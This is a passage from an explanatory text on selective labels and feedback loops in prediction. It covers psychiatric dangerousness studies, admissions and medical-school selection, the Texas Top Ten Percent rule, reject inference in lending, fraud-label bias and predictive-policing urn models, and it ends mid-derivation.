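Steadman and Cocozza's next project included the missing comparison group. They followed 256 New York defendants who faced felony charges but were too mentally ill to stand trial. The court required psychiatrists to state whether each defendant was dangerous. Those judged dangerous and those judged not dangerous all went first to maximum-security hospitals, and the researchers collected hospital and arrest records for three years.

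| Outcome | Judged dangerous | Judged not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assaultive during the first hospital stay | 42% | 36% |
| Assaultive after transfer to a civil hospital | 8% | 0% |
| Rearrested for any crime after release | 49% | 54% |
| Arrested for a violent crime after release | 14% (13 of 96) | 16% (11 of 70) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the differences after release were the opposite of what the predictions implied. Steadman concluded that the predictions were "not accurate at all".

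This is stronger evidence against the psychiatrists than the Baxstrom figures, but it has two weaknesses. Because the groups were small, chance could have shifted the difference in violent arrest rates by about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate could have been several points higher for the defendants judged dangerous than for the others. Also, although the study was designed to check predictions of danger, it still had selective labels, because the arrest figures leave out everyone who stayed in an institution for the whole three years. If hospitals kept the most violent of the defendants judged dangerous and released the calmer ones, the figures would make the psychiatrists' predictions look less accurate than they were.

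A study in Massachusetts reached the opposite conclusion. Kozol and colleagues, whose work Steadman reviews, assessed patients at a center for dangerous offenders in Bridgewater, most of them convicted of sex offenses. Of the 386 patients whom the team recommended for release, 8% committed another violent offense. Courts also released 49 patients against the team's advice, and 34.7% of them committed another violent offense. That is nearly two false positives for every correct prediction, but it is also more than four times the rate in the recommended group.

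Steadman objects that the two groups had unequal time in which to offend. The team had recommended 82 of the 386 only after an average of 43 months of treatment, which left them between 5 and 11 months at liberty before the study ended. The treated patients among the 49 were at liberty for 18 to 24 months. The shorter time at liberty for the 82 cannot by itself account for the gap, because even if none of them had reoffended, the rate among the other 304 recommended patients would have been only about 10%. But nobody reported how long those 304, or the 31 untreated patients in the comparison group, had been at liberty, so the size of the real difference is unknown.

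Courts probably did not choose the 49 at random either. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, notes that most data on the accuracy of such predictions came from patients whom courts had released against psychiatric advice. A judge who overruled a psychiatrist may have had good reason to think the patient safer than most. If so, the released patients would be less violent than those who stayed, and the psychiatrists would seem to have exaggerated the danger more than they did. Evidence from the Baxstrom ruling is less open to this criticism because the ruling covered a whole class of patients at once.

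### Juveniles whom judges considered dangerous

*Preventive Detention and the Judicial Prediction of Dangerousness for Juveniles* (Fagan and Guggenheim, 1996) used a natural experiment to test the predictions of judges instead of psychiatrists. It studied juveniles who went free even though judges had wanted to detain them before trial as dangerous. Judges in such cases usually rely on the juvenile's criminal record, the seriousness of the current charge and their own discretion.

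Judges predicted reasonably well who would commit some crime before trial, but they predicted violent crime so poorly that Fagan and Guggenheim called the performance unacceptable. The law in many states justified detention by the danger to the community, so the judges were worse at the prediction the law required. Fagan and Guggenheim concluded that detention prevented too little crime to justify the harm to defendants, which included worse case outcomes and heavier punishments.

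Detention may also create some of the crime that seems to justify it. *Pretrial Juvenile Detention* (Baron, Jacob and Ryan, 2022) estimated that detaining juveniles before trial made them 25% more likely to be arrested as adults. If a detained 15-year-old is arrested at 20, the judge may have correctly predicted the risk, or detention may have contributed to the arrest. A juvenile who went free despite the judge's wishes provides a better test of the judge's prediction, because detention did not affect what happened next.

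Later research on psychiatric patients was more favorable to prediction. Steadman's 2000 review describes work from the early 1990s in which clinicians assessed male patients more accurately than chance. They did worse with women because they underestimated how often women were violent. Researchers had begun to ask patients about their own violence as well as checking official records, so they found incidents that had never led to an arrest. If records miss much of the violence, some predictions counted as false positives were correct.

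Steadman and his colleagues also built a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next, from interviews with 939 patients after they left acute psychiatric care. About 18.6% of all the patients were violent. In the groups the tree classed as high risk, an average of 45% were violent during the first 20 weeks, compared with 5% in the low-risk groups. The researchers left more than a quarter of patients unclassified because they doubted that anyone could sort those in the middle of the range. These results make it hard to argue that violence is unpredictable. They don't show that the psychiatrists of the 1960s could predict it, since those psychiatrists used different methods, and they cover only patients whom a hospital had already decided to discharge.

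### Why an admissions test can look weak

Universities have a similar gap in their records, because only the students they admit receive grades. If a university admits mainly applicants with high scores on an admissions test, its students' scores will be close together, and differences in motivation, health or teaching will account for most of the differences in their grades. The test will then look like a poor predictor of grades, even if the refused applicants would have struggled. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

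The effect is the reverse of a self-fulfilling prediction. The more a university relies on a good test, the weaker the test will look in the university's own data.

Researchers usually measure the value of a test by its correlation with later grades. A correlation of 0 means that the scores give no help in predicting grades with a straight line, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict grades perfectly. Suppose the correlation among admitted students is 0.20, and applicants' scores spread twice as widely as admitted students' scores. The standard correction estimates the correlation among all applicants as follows:

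1. Choose units in which test scores and grades both have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 among admitted students. A correlation of 0.20 then means that one extra unit of test score goes with an extra 0.20 units of grades.
2. The variance of the grades, which is the square of their standard deviation, is also 1. Test scores account for 0.20² = 0.04 of it, and everything else accounts for 0.96.
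3. Applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 2. If an extra unit of score is worth the same 0.20 units of grades to them, scores account for (0.20 × 2)² = 0.16. Everything else still accounts for 0.96.
4. The total variance among applicants is therefore 0.16 + 0.96 = 1.12. Scores account for 0.16 / 1.12, or about 14%, and the square root of that share is a correlation of about 0.38.

In general, if r is the correlation among admitted students and applicants' scores spread u times as widely, the corrected correlation is

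R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The same test accounts for 4% of the variation in grades among admitted students and 14% among applicants. The second figure is the relevant one for choosing whom to admit.

The correction makes three assumptions about people the university never taught. An extra point on the test must predict the same rise in grades among low scorers as among high scorers. Grades must vary as much around the predicted value for refused applicants as for admitted ones. And the university must have selected students by test scores alone, or at least used no other criterion that helps predict grades.

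The last assumption is usually false. A university might accept applicants with low scores only if they had outstanding references. Those students might do nearly as well as the high scorers, which could lower the observed correlation to 0.05. The correction would raise it only to about 0.10, even though the test might predict very well how the many low scorers without outstanding references would do. The correction adjusts for the narrow range of scores among accepted students, but not for the references that admissions staff also used to choose them.

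The first assumption can also fail in the other direction. If scores stop mattering below a certain level, extending the line fitted to admitted students to everyone else will make the test look better than it is. As with judges' release rates, the only way to avoid extrapolating is to observe some of the people who would have been refused.

### Medical students who were not the first choice

The Battalion (1979), a student newspaper in Texas, reported in April that the University of Texas medical school in Houston would increase its next entering class from 150 students to 200. About 2,300 people had applied for the 150 places in the current class. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) write in *Belief in the unstructured interview* that the state legislature forced the school to take the extra students late in the season, after it had already rejected them. The school had based those rejections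 largely on interviews in which interviewers could ask whatever they liked.

DeVaul and colleagues compared the two groups in a 1987 study, which Dana and colleagues summarize. By the end of medical school and one year of further training, the initially rejected students did not differ meaningfully from the others in academic or clinical performance, honors, or dropout rate. The interviews had apparently failed to identify the better future doctors.

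Dana and colleagues' own experiment makes this interpretation more plausible. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for a semester. The interviewers also received the student's earlier grade average. Their predictions correlated at 0.31 with the actual grade averages. When participants predicted the grades of someone they had not interviewed, the correlation was 0.61. Using the earlier average alone would have given 0.65.

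In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly answered questions in the second half of the interview by an arbitrary rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. Interviewers who received these answers predicted grades no worse than the others and were just as likely to feel they had learned something useful. The data included interviewees' grades however the interview went, so restriction of range from the interviewers' choices could not explain the poor predictions. The experiment's main limitation is that it used only five interviewees and seven semester averages.

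The extra students in the Houston study had reached the interview stage, so the school had already judged them strong enough to consider seriously. Their success is evidence about the last step of selection. It does not show that the applicants removed at earlier steps, who made up most of the 2,300, would have done equally well.

A larger comparison comes from the University of Kansas School of Medicine, which offers places to applicants on a main list and fills any declined places from an alternate list. Researchers compared students from the two lists among 1,188 who entered between 1997 and 2003. They looked at grades in basic and clinical sciences, two national licensing examinations, results of applications for specialist training, and ratings from the directors of that training.

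The alternates generally had slightly weaker records when they applied and slightly weaker results afterwards, but the differences were probably of no practical importance. So the school's ranking contained some information, but not enough to matter much near the cut-off. We should expect this even from a good ranking, because the last person on the main list and the first on the alternate list are almost equally strong. The result would be more surprising if the school had also admitted people from the bottom of the ranking.

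Jardine, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Alternate list matriculants*, also found no consistent difference in grades or licensing scores between alternates and first-choice students at another medical school. But they had only 23 alternates from ten years of admissions, too few to add much to the evidence from Kansas. Three of the alternates (13.0%) went before a committee that reviews students' progress, compared with 17.2% of the first-choice students. If a fourth had, the alternates' rate would have been the higher one.

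Students admitted from further below the usual standard have not always done so well. *Are different medical school admission tests associated with the outcomes of a simulation-based OSCE?* compares fourth-year medical students who had entered by different routes. (An OSCE is a practical examination made up of short clinical tasks.) Some had entered through a waiting-list quota, generally with lower grades than students admitted for their excellent grades. The waiting-list students did significantly worse on a multiple-choice examination of medical knowledge, but not on communication with patients. Earlier research had found dropout rates of up to 20% among such students. "Waiting list" can therefore refer to people who narrowly missed a place or to people whom the ordinary rules would never have admitted, and a result for one group is weak evidence about the other.

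A lottery gives a fairer comparison than an alternate list because the school's opinion does not determine who wins. Lenders can do the same by accepting some applicants at random. In *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students*, Lucieer, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2015) compared two groups who followed the same curriculum at a medical school in Rotterdam. Students selected for non-academic qualities did no better in the early years than students admitted by lottery. This agrees with the Houston result, although early grades may not show the benefits of selecting for these qualities.

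### The Texas Top Ten Percent rule

All these medical students received the education that their school had reserved for its chosen applicants, so their results show how people do *if admitted* rather than the ability they already had. The Houston school might have misjudged the applicants it rejected, or it might have judged them correctly and then trained them well enough to close the gap. The records fit either explanation because they contain no outcomes for similar applicants who stayed rejected.

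A change in Texas admissions policy allowed economists to study both the students it let in and the students it kept out. From 1998, the state guaranteed every student in the top tenth of a Texas high school class a place at any of its public universities, including the most selective, the University of Texas at Austin. Top students at schools that had rarely sent anyone to Austin now had a right to enter. To make room, Austin had to turn away some students who ranked below the top tenth at schools that had traditionally sent many.

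*Winners and Losers* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2020) calls these groups "Pulled In" and "Pushed Out". The state's records follow students through high school, public college and work, so a student whom Austin refused still has an outcome on file. This is a great advantage over any one university's records, which end when it rejects an applicant.

Texas had not systematically collected class ranks before the rule, so the researchers still had to work out who belonged to each group. They trained a model on later students, whose eligibility they knew, and used it to estimate which students in every year were probably in the top tenth. They then compared the change in each group's results after 1998 with the change among students the rule was unlikely to affect. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the groups' results would have changed by the same amount without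 the rule. For example, if graduation rates rose by 5 points in the affected group and 2 points in the unaffected one, the estimated effect of the rule would be 3 points.

Pulled In students became more likely to attend Austin, to attend any public four-year college, and to complete a degree within six years of leaving high school. There was also some evidence that they earned more about a decade after high school. Those who went to Austin because of the rule graduated at about the same rate as the average student there. The results do not support the warning by some critics of such policies about "mismatch", the idea that students do worse at a university whose usual standards they would not have met.

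Pushed Out students became less likely to attend Austin. About two-thirds of those displaced went to less selective public four-year colleges, and the other third went to community colleges. Their graduation rates and earnings did not fall measurably. Before the rule, such students had graduated from Austin at below-average rates, so the old admission system had not been admitting the students most likely to succeed there.

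On average, the Pulled In students had higher test scores, more advanced classes and fewer absences than the Pushed Out students. Many might never have applied to Austin under the old rules, and publicity around the guarantee could have persuaded some to go to college who otherwise wouldn't have. Austin's old records would have had no outcomes for the Pulled In students. Those who never applied would not even have appeared as rejections, so a correction that started from Austin's applicants would have missed them.

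The researchers cannot separate the benefit of attending a more selective college from the benefit of attending college at all. They also cannot fully explain why one group gained and the other did not lose. They suggest that Pushed Out students had more family support and so depended less on what their college provided.

That possibility affects what a university should try to predict. Suppose two students compete for one place. The first has a 90% chance of graduating if admitted and an 88% chance at another college. The second has an 80% chance if admitted and a 60% chance elsewhere. A university that wants the highest graduation rate should admit the first student, but a state that wants the most graduates should give the place to the second, since the expected number of graduates is then 0.80 + 0.88 = 1.68 rather than 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of success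 at the university would therefore rank the students in the wrong order for the state's goal. The university could not discover this from its own records, because they contain no outcomes from the other college.

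## Can lenders infer what refused borrowers would have done?

The American company LendingClub, which matched borrowers with investors online, published files on both the loans it issued and the applicants it rejected. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on what such records can prove, counts 53,367 loans from 2012 and 337,277 rejections, leaving out loans that had not yet run their course. About 86% of the applicants therefore have no repayment record. Of the borrowers, 8,644 defaulted, so the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 89%, if all of them would have.

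Lenders use *reject inference* to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, and they train or test models with the estimates. They don't always need it. Banasik and Crook explain in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (2007) that a model fitted only to accepted applicants can be right for all applicants if the lender's decisions used no relevant fact that the model lacks, and if the pattern among accepted applicants continues among the refused. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, accepted borrowers might have zero to three late payments on file, with each one adding two percentage points to the risk of default. Refused applicants might have four to ten, and the risk might climb much faster in that range.

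### Filling in the missing repayments

Perhaps the most common method is reweighting, also called augmentation. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, set out the steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts, from the file, whether the lender accepted each applicant.
2. Sort all applicants into bands by their predicted chance of acceptance.
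3. In each band, divide the total number of applicants by the number accepted. The result is the weight of each accepted applicant.
4. Fit the default model to the accepted applicants, using these weights.

If the lender accepted 20 of the 100 applicants in a band, the model counts each of the 20 as five people. If 4 of those accepted applicants defaulted, the model treats the band as having 20 defaults. This assumes that the 80 refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as the accepted ones. The same assumption failed for the young defendants with gang tattoos.

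Another approach assigns refused applicants a default rate directly. The crudest version counts them all as defaults. A more careful version, *parceling*, sets a rate for each range of scores. If 20% of accepted applicants in a range default, the lender might assume that refused applicants in the same range are 1.5 times as likely to default, and label a random 30% of them as defaults. This allows for the possibility that loan officers saw something worrying that isn't in the file. But the multiplier of 1.5 is a guess that the lender can't check against its own records.

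Such checks can easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, acknowledges that training a model on approved applicants provides no evidence about rejected ones. It then scores the rejected applicants with the existing model, finds that none comes out as low-risk, and concludes that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But this shows only that the model's scores match the earlier decisions, and both could be wrong about the same people.

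Credit bureaus offer better evidence because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and the bureaus record whether they repay. Crook and Banasik cite a study of business leases in which such data brought predicted default rates considerably closer to the actual ones. Bureau data show real outcomes, but only for applicants whom another lender accepted, and on that lender's terms.

### Why a fixed cut-off defeats reweighting

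Reweighting needs at least one accepted applicant in every band. If a lender refuses everyone below a fixed score, the bands below it contain no accepted applicants, and calculating their weights would mean dividing by zero. LendingClub had such a rule. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports that the lowest credit score on any loan LendingClub funded from 2014 applications was 662, and that 66% of the applicants it declined had lower scores, so reweighting the funded loans cannot make them represent those applicants.

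A lender that makes a few exceptions avoids the division by zero, but its estimate then depends heavily on a few people. Banasik and Crook give an example in which the 37 accepted applicants with the lowest predicted chances of acceptance stood in for 4,641 people, or about 125 each. In a German bank's records that Bücker analyzed, one accepted applicant would have counted as 307. The bank had received 9,780 applications, but after weighting, the data carried only as much information as about 342 equally weighted ones. An applicant accepted against the bank's usual practice also probably has something unusual in their favor, so they represent the 306 others poorly.

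### Learning from surprising approvals

The economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for unrecorded facts that influenced a decision. In lending, his method fits two equations together, one for acceptance and one for default. Each has an error term for whatever the recorded facts do not explain, and the method estimates the correlation ρ between the two error terms.

Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of acceptance based on the file, but a loan officer approves the loan anyway. If borrowers like this default less often than their files would lead us to expect, the officers were probably responding to something favorable that the files don't show. In that case ρ is negative, and the model predicts that refused applicants are riskier than they look on file. If ρ is zero, the officers' departures from the usual pattern were unrelated to risk, and no correction is necessary.

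The method works only if the acceptance equation fails to predict some of the lender's decisions. A lender that follows its scorecard exactly makes no such decisions, so the acceptance equation has no error for the default error to correlate with. Banasik and Crook call it paradoxical that perfect knowledge of the acceptance rule makes both reweighting and this kind of correction impossible.

Bücker proves a similar result for a newer method, which needs a "shadow variable", a fact that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on whether the lender accepted the applicant. If the lender accepts people by a score built to predict default, any fact that helps the score predict default will also affect acceptance, so no such variable can exist among the facts available to the score. An earlier analysis of the German bank, which Bücker co-authored, used the number of months at the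 current address as its shadow variable, but this barely predicted default, though it also barely affected acceptance. The analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one with the same file. Bücker's reanalysis gives a range of 1.6 to about 630,000 for that ratio.

### What happened when lenders accepted almost everyone

Some lenders have collected the missing outcomes by lending to people they would normally refuse. In 1997 a British lender approved virtually everyone who applied for one of its products, when it would normally have accepted about two-thirds of them, and recorded whom it would have refused. According to Banasik and Crook, the lender "would occasionally absorb the cost" of this to obtain complete data.

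The missing outcomes mattered very little for training. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) found "only a minimal difference" in accuracy between a model fitted to the applicants whom the lender would normally have accepted and one fitted to everybody. In Crook and Banasik's tests on the same data, the two models had AUCs of 0.782 and 0.784. Reweighting lowered the AUC to 0.777, a larger loss than the missing outcomes had caused. The lender's usual standards were fairly loose, and nearly 30% of the people it would have accepted had their accounts passed to debt recovery within a year, so the training data already included many bad borrowers.

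Banasik and Crook therefore simulated stricter lenders. The strictest accepted only the best fifth of applicants. A model fitted to that fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model fitted to everyone. The gap left room for improvement, but reweighting lowered the first model's accuracy to 69.2%, and a Heckman-type model, whose estimated ρ was close to zero, did no better than an ordinary one.

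The strict lender's model ranked applicants tolerably well, but it lost accuracy mostly because it put the cutoff between good and bad borrowers in the wrong place. It had been fitted to a group in which almost everyone repaid. Moving the cutoff to match the true share of bad borrowers among all applicants raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6%, about two-thirds of the possible gain. The only information the lender needed about the applicants it refused was what share of them were bad borrowers.

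*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent test using data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models using different ways of handling 18,047 refused applicants, and tested them all on the random sample.

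| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans if the lender accepts the best 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Assume default rates (parceling) | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman-type model (best version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Label a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. It sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those who differ least, because they would add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the most confidence, and a more powerful model trains on the result. Labeling every refused applicant produced worse models, because the errors in the labels outweighed the benefit of a more representative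 sample. The Heckman-type model might have done better at a lender whose staff often overrode the scorecard. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, and in the researchers' simulations the Heckman-type model overtook their method only when staff overrode more than a fifth of the scorecard's decisions.

A fall in bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1% is useful, but it is small compared with the error from *testing* a model on accepted applicants alone. At Monedo, such tests typically misestimated the model's true AUC by about 0.12. In the British data, a model that classified 76% of accepted applicants correctly did so for only 71% of all applicants. The simulated strict lender's model looked even better, with 89% correct among the applicants it would accept, but 89% of those people repaid, so approving all of them would have been about as accurate.

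Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01 by including refused applicants in the test. They used an existing scorecard's estimates to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, calculated the AUC, and averaged the result over many draws. They estimated that better testing would add about $29 to the profit on a $375 loan, by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept, while better training would add only about $3. These figures depend on assumed interest rates and losses. The procedure resembles the circular check in *AI-BAAM*, since it relies on an old scorecard's estimates for people the lender refused. But Monedo's random approvals showed that the results were close to the truth, which a lender without such a sample could not check.

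Newer methods have not settled the question. In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) criticize "blind extrapolation" from accepted to refused applicants and label only the refused applicants who most resemble accepted ones. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, a paper on the same method, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on refused applicants. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, notes that some specialists still attribute any benefit from these techniques to chance.

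### Paying for the missing outcomes

Suppose a lender picks 100 refused applicants at random and lends each of them 5,000 euros. Thirty default, and the lender loses 3,000 euros, or 60%, on each of their loans. The experiment costs 90,000 euros before interest. If the other 70 borrowers pay 500 euros each in interest, the net cost is 55,000 euros.

The estimated default rate among the people the lender refuses is 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%. Lending to a group on these terms is profitable only if fewer than one in seven borrowers (about 14%) default, so the lender was right to refuse these applicants as a group.

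The lender still doesn't know whether the group contains people worth lending to. If 20 of the 100 were self-employed, the standard error for them alone would be about 10 points. Halving the original standard error would take 400 loans and cost 360,000 euros before interest. A lender can therefore estimate the overall rate fairly cheaply, but the detail a model needs to tell refused applicants apart is expensive. In Banasik and Crook's simulation of a strict lender, though, knowing the overall rate provided about two-thirds of the possible gain. In experiments on the effects of repeated retraining, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) also found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose the problem at almost no cost.

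A lender can add some randomness to its ordinary decisions instead of running a separate experiment. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why this may be necessary, using the example of a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid and knows applicants' credit scores but not how scores relate to repayment. The bank starts with a cautious cut-off, fits a model to the resulting loans, and uses the model from then on. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's later decisions were practically useless, however many loans the bank had made. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

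Starting with a lower cut-off is only a partial solution, because any fixed cut-off excludes some people, whose outcomes the bank never sees. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank can never reach the best rule if its first rule is too strict and each later rule refuses every kind of applicant the previous one refused. Some learning algorithms lead to this because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, which never includes wrongly refused applicants. A model that extrapolates might lower its cut-off by luck, but the bank couldn't count on it.

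They propose instead giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The bank can accept everyone who looks safe and, say, one in 20 of those who look doubtful, then count each doubtful borrower it accepted as 20 people. This is still reweighting, but the bank has chosen the probability of acceptance itself and made sure it is never zero. The proof doesn't strictly require randomness, and the bank could accept every twentieth doubtful applicant. But a smaller chance of acceptance means larger weights, which makes the result depend more on a handful of borrowers.

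Test loans can harm borrowers as well as the lender. In the example of 100 loans, 30 people end up with a debt they could not repay and a default on their credit record, which may make their next loan harder to get. The other 70 get a loan they would otherwise not have had. Much of the benefit goes to the lender and to future applicants whom the improved model assesses more accurately. Kilbertus and colleagues note that society may not find all such policies equally acceptable, and describe releasing defendants by a coin flip as unethical. A lender could reduce the harm by making its test loans smaller or pursuing defaults less aggressively, but it would then learn how people repay loans on those terms rather than on its usual ones.

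### When the interest rate changes the outcome

Many lenders charge higher interest to applicants they consider risky instead of refusing them. This *risk-based pricing* can make a prediction of default partly self-fulfilling. On a three-year loan of 5,000 euros, the monthly payment is about 161 euros at an annual rate of 10% and 199 euros at 25%. Some borrowers who could have paid 161 euros a month will miss payments of 199 euros.

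High interest rates and defaults would go together even if a higher rate never caused anyone to default. Lenders charge more to people they already consider risky, and a high rate drives away safer applicants, who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. To isolate the rate's effect on default, someone has to change the rate for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran an experiment with a South African lender, published in 2009 as *Observing Unobservables*. The lender mailed 58,000 former clients offers at randomly chosen interest rates. After a client accepted, the lender sometimes revealed a lower rate, also chosen at random. Clients who had accepted the same offer but ended up with different rates had selected themselves in the same way, so any difference in their repayment came from the terms of the loan. The lender also told some clients, chosen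 at random, that they would get cheap loans in future if they repaid. The researchers roughly estimated that 13% to 21% of defaults came from the way borrowers responded to their terms, which includes the effect of the promised future loans as well as the interest rate.

Mortgages provide evidence of how payment size affects repayment. In *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (2017), Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied American home loans whose interest rates had fallen sharply under the terms of the contract, not because of anything the borrower did. They reported that halving the payment reduced the rate at which borrowers fell behind by about 55%. Risk-based pricing rarely doubles a payment, so its effect should usually be smaller, and people may treat a small personal loan differently from a mortgage.

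These estimates suggest that price causes some defaults, but they don't support the idea that risk scores merely create the risk they predict. A model trained on the records may attribute the extra defaults to the borrowers instead of the price, and the lender may then raise the price again to cover them. Reject inference would not reveal this mistake, because the borrowers who pay the higher rate all have outcomes on file, but charging a random few of them the standard rate would reveal it.

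### Blocked accounts

Lenders have no outcome on record for the applicants they refuse. In fraud detection, firms can end up recording a false one. When a bank blocks an application for a new account because a model flagged it as fraudulent, no account exists in which fraud could occur. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that firms nevertheless commonly train later models on blocked applications as if they were confirmed frauds.

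Fraud is rare, so most of the fraud labels a bank gives to blocked applications can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches half of them while flagging 5% of the honest applicants. It blocks 50 fraudsters and 495 honest people. If the bank labels all 545 as frauds, about nine in ten of the labels are false, and the next model will learn to flag people who resemble the 495 honest people.

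Pombal and colleagues simulated this with more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained each new model on data that counted everyone flagged by an earlier model as a fraudster, and set its cut-off to flag 5% of the applicants recorded as honest. Using the original labels, they found that the real share of honest older applicants flagged rose from about 8% in the first round to about 30% in the fourth. Even when they set separate cut-offs for younger and older applicants to make the recorded error rates equal, the real rates tended to diverge.

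*SR-Fraud* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting payment fraud, tests a way to estimate whether blocked transactions would have turned out to be fraudulent, using other transactions as a stand-in. The system caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than an existing model when it used the stand-in, and 15.0 points more when it used the true labels. It chose the same type of blocked transaction to release in both cases. According to the paper, this does not reveal whether any particular blocked transaction was fraudulent.

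A bank could also let a random few flagged applications through, but some would be real frauds, which could harm the people whose identities were stolen. It is often safer to investigate a random sample of blocked applications, which can reveal many of the bank's false alarms without opening any accounts. This works because an applicant using a stolen identity is already committing fraud when they apply. Lenders lack this option because whether someone will repay a loan isn't settled until they have it.

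## When do police predictions confirm themselves?

Police records leave out crimes that no victim reported and no officer saw. When a model sends patrols to a neighborhood, officers there record offenses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A later version of the model, trained on those records, will predict still more crime there.

PredPol, for years one of the best-known systems of this kind in the United States, divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and flags the squares with the highest predicted crime for each shift. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes. The predicted rate for a square is

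λ = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt),

where μ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over past incidents in the square, and t is the time since each one. θ sets how much an incident raises the prediction, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades, as the risk of aftershocks does. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out that the only incidents in this formula are those in police records. PredPol therefore predicts where police will learn of crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

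### Two districts and an urn

To study the loop on its own, Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer, two districts and an urn of colored balls:

1. Fill the urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to past records of crime.
2. Each morning, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that district, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same color. Otherwise add nothing.
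4. Do the same the next day with the updated urn.

The officer in this model is honest and discovers crime at each district's true rate, so any distortion comes from the loop.

Take two districts where the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on any visit. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the first discovery raises that district's chance of the next visit from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes another discovery there more likely. The split eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere, and every division of the patrols is equally likely. With more balls at the start, luck matters less and history matters more. If A starts with 60 of 100 balls because officers used to patrol it more, it will on average keep 60% of the patrols forever, although the two districts are identical. (In general, the final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers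 of balls.)

If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols. While patrols are split evenly, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. B then gets more than half the patrols, which increases its advantage in new balls, so its share keeps growing toward 100%.

B can take a very long time to dominate the urn, though. The number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1, which is the ratio of the two crime rates. If the urn started with many balls, split evenly, it would have to grow more than a billionfold before B held 90% of it. Over any realistic period, the starting balls and early luck would matter far more than the one-point difference in crime.

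The feedback loop can run much faster in a system that discards old records, as PredPol does, because each new incident then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving all of them.

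### Discounting what patrols find

The remedy is to give less weight to discoveries in places where a patrol was likely. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and both districts have a 10% rate, so the officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues would discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. If B's rate were 11%, the officer would discover 11 crimes there and the system would keep 9.9 of them on average, so the kept records would have the same 10-to-11 ratio as the two rates. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new one only if the two colors differ.

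With this rule, the simulated patrols moved toward the right shares. The rule also worked when the researchers used it to filter the data going into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm itself, although the predictions remained noisy.

Like the reweighting of loan records, this method fails wherever there is no chance of an observation. The simulations avoided this by choosing at random where to send the officer, with probability proportional to predicted crime. If a department always patrols the highest-ranked squares and never the others, it makes no discoveries in the others, so the method has none to keep from those squares.

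However, victims and witnesses report about 80% of recorded crimes, and police on the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Residents can call the police wherever the patrol is, so their reports move the prediction back toward the true rates, provided that people in both districts are equally willing to call.

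The urn model can include these reports. Let w be the weight on crimes that patrols discover and 1 − w the weight on crimes that residents report. If x is B's long-run share of the patrols, it must equal B's share of the new balls:

x = λ_B(1 − w + wx) / [λ_A(1 − wx) + λ_B(1 − w + wx)].

With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the solutions are as follows:

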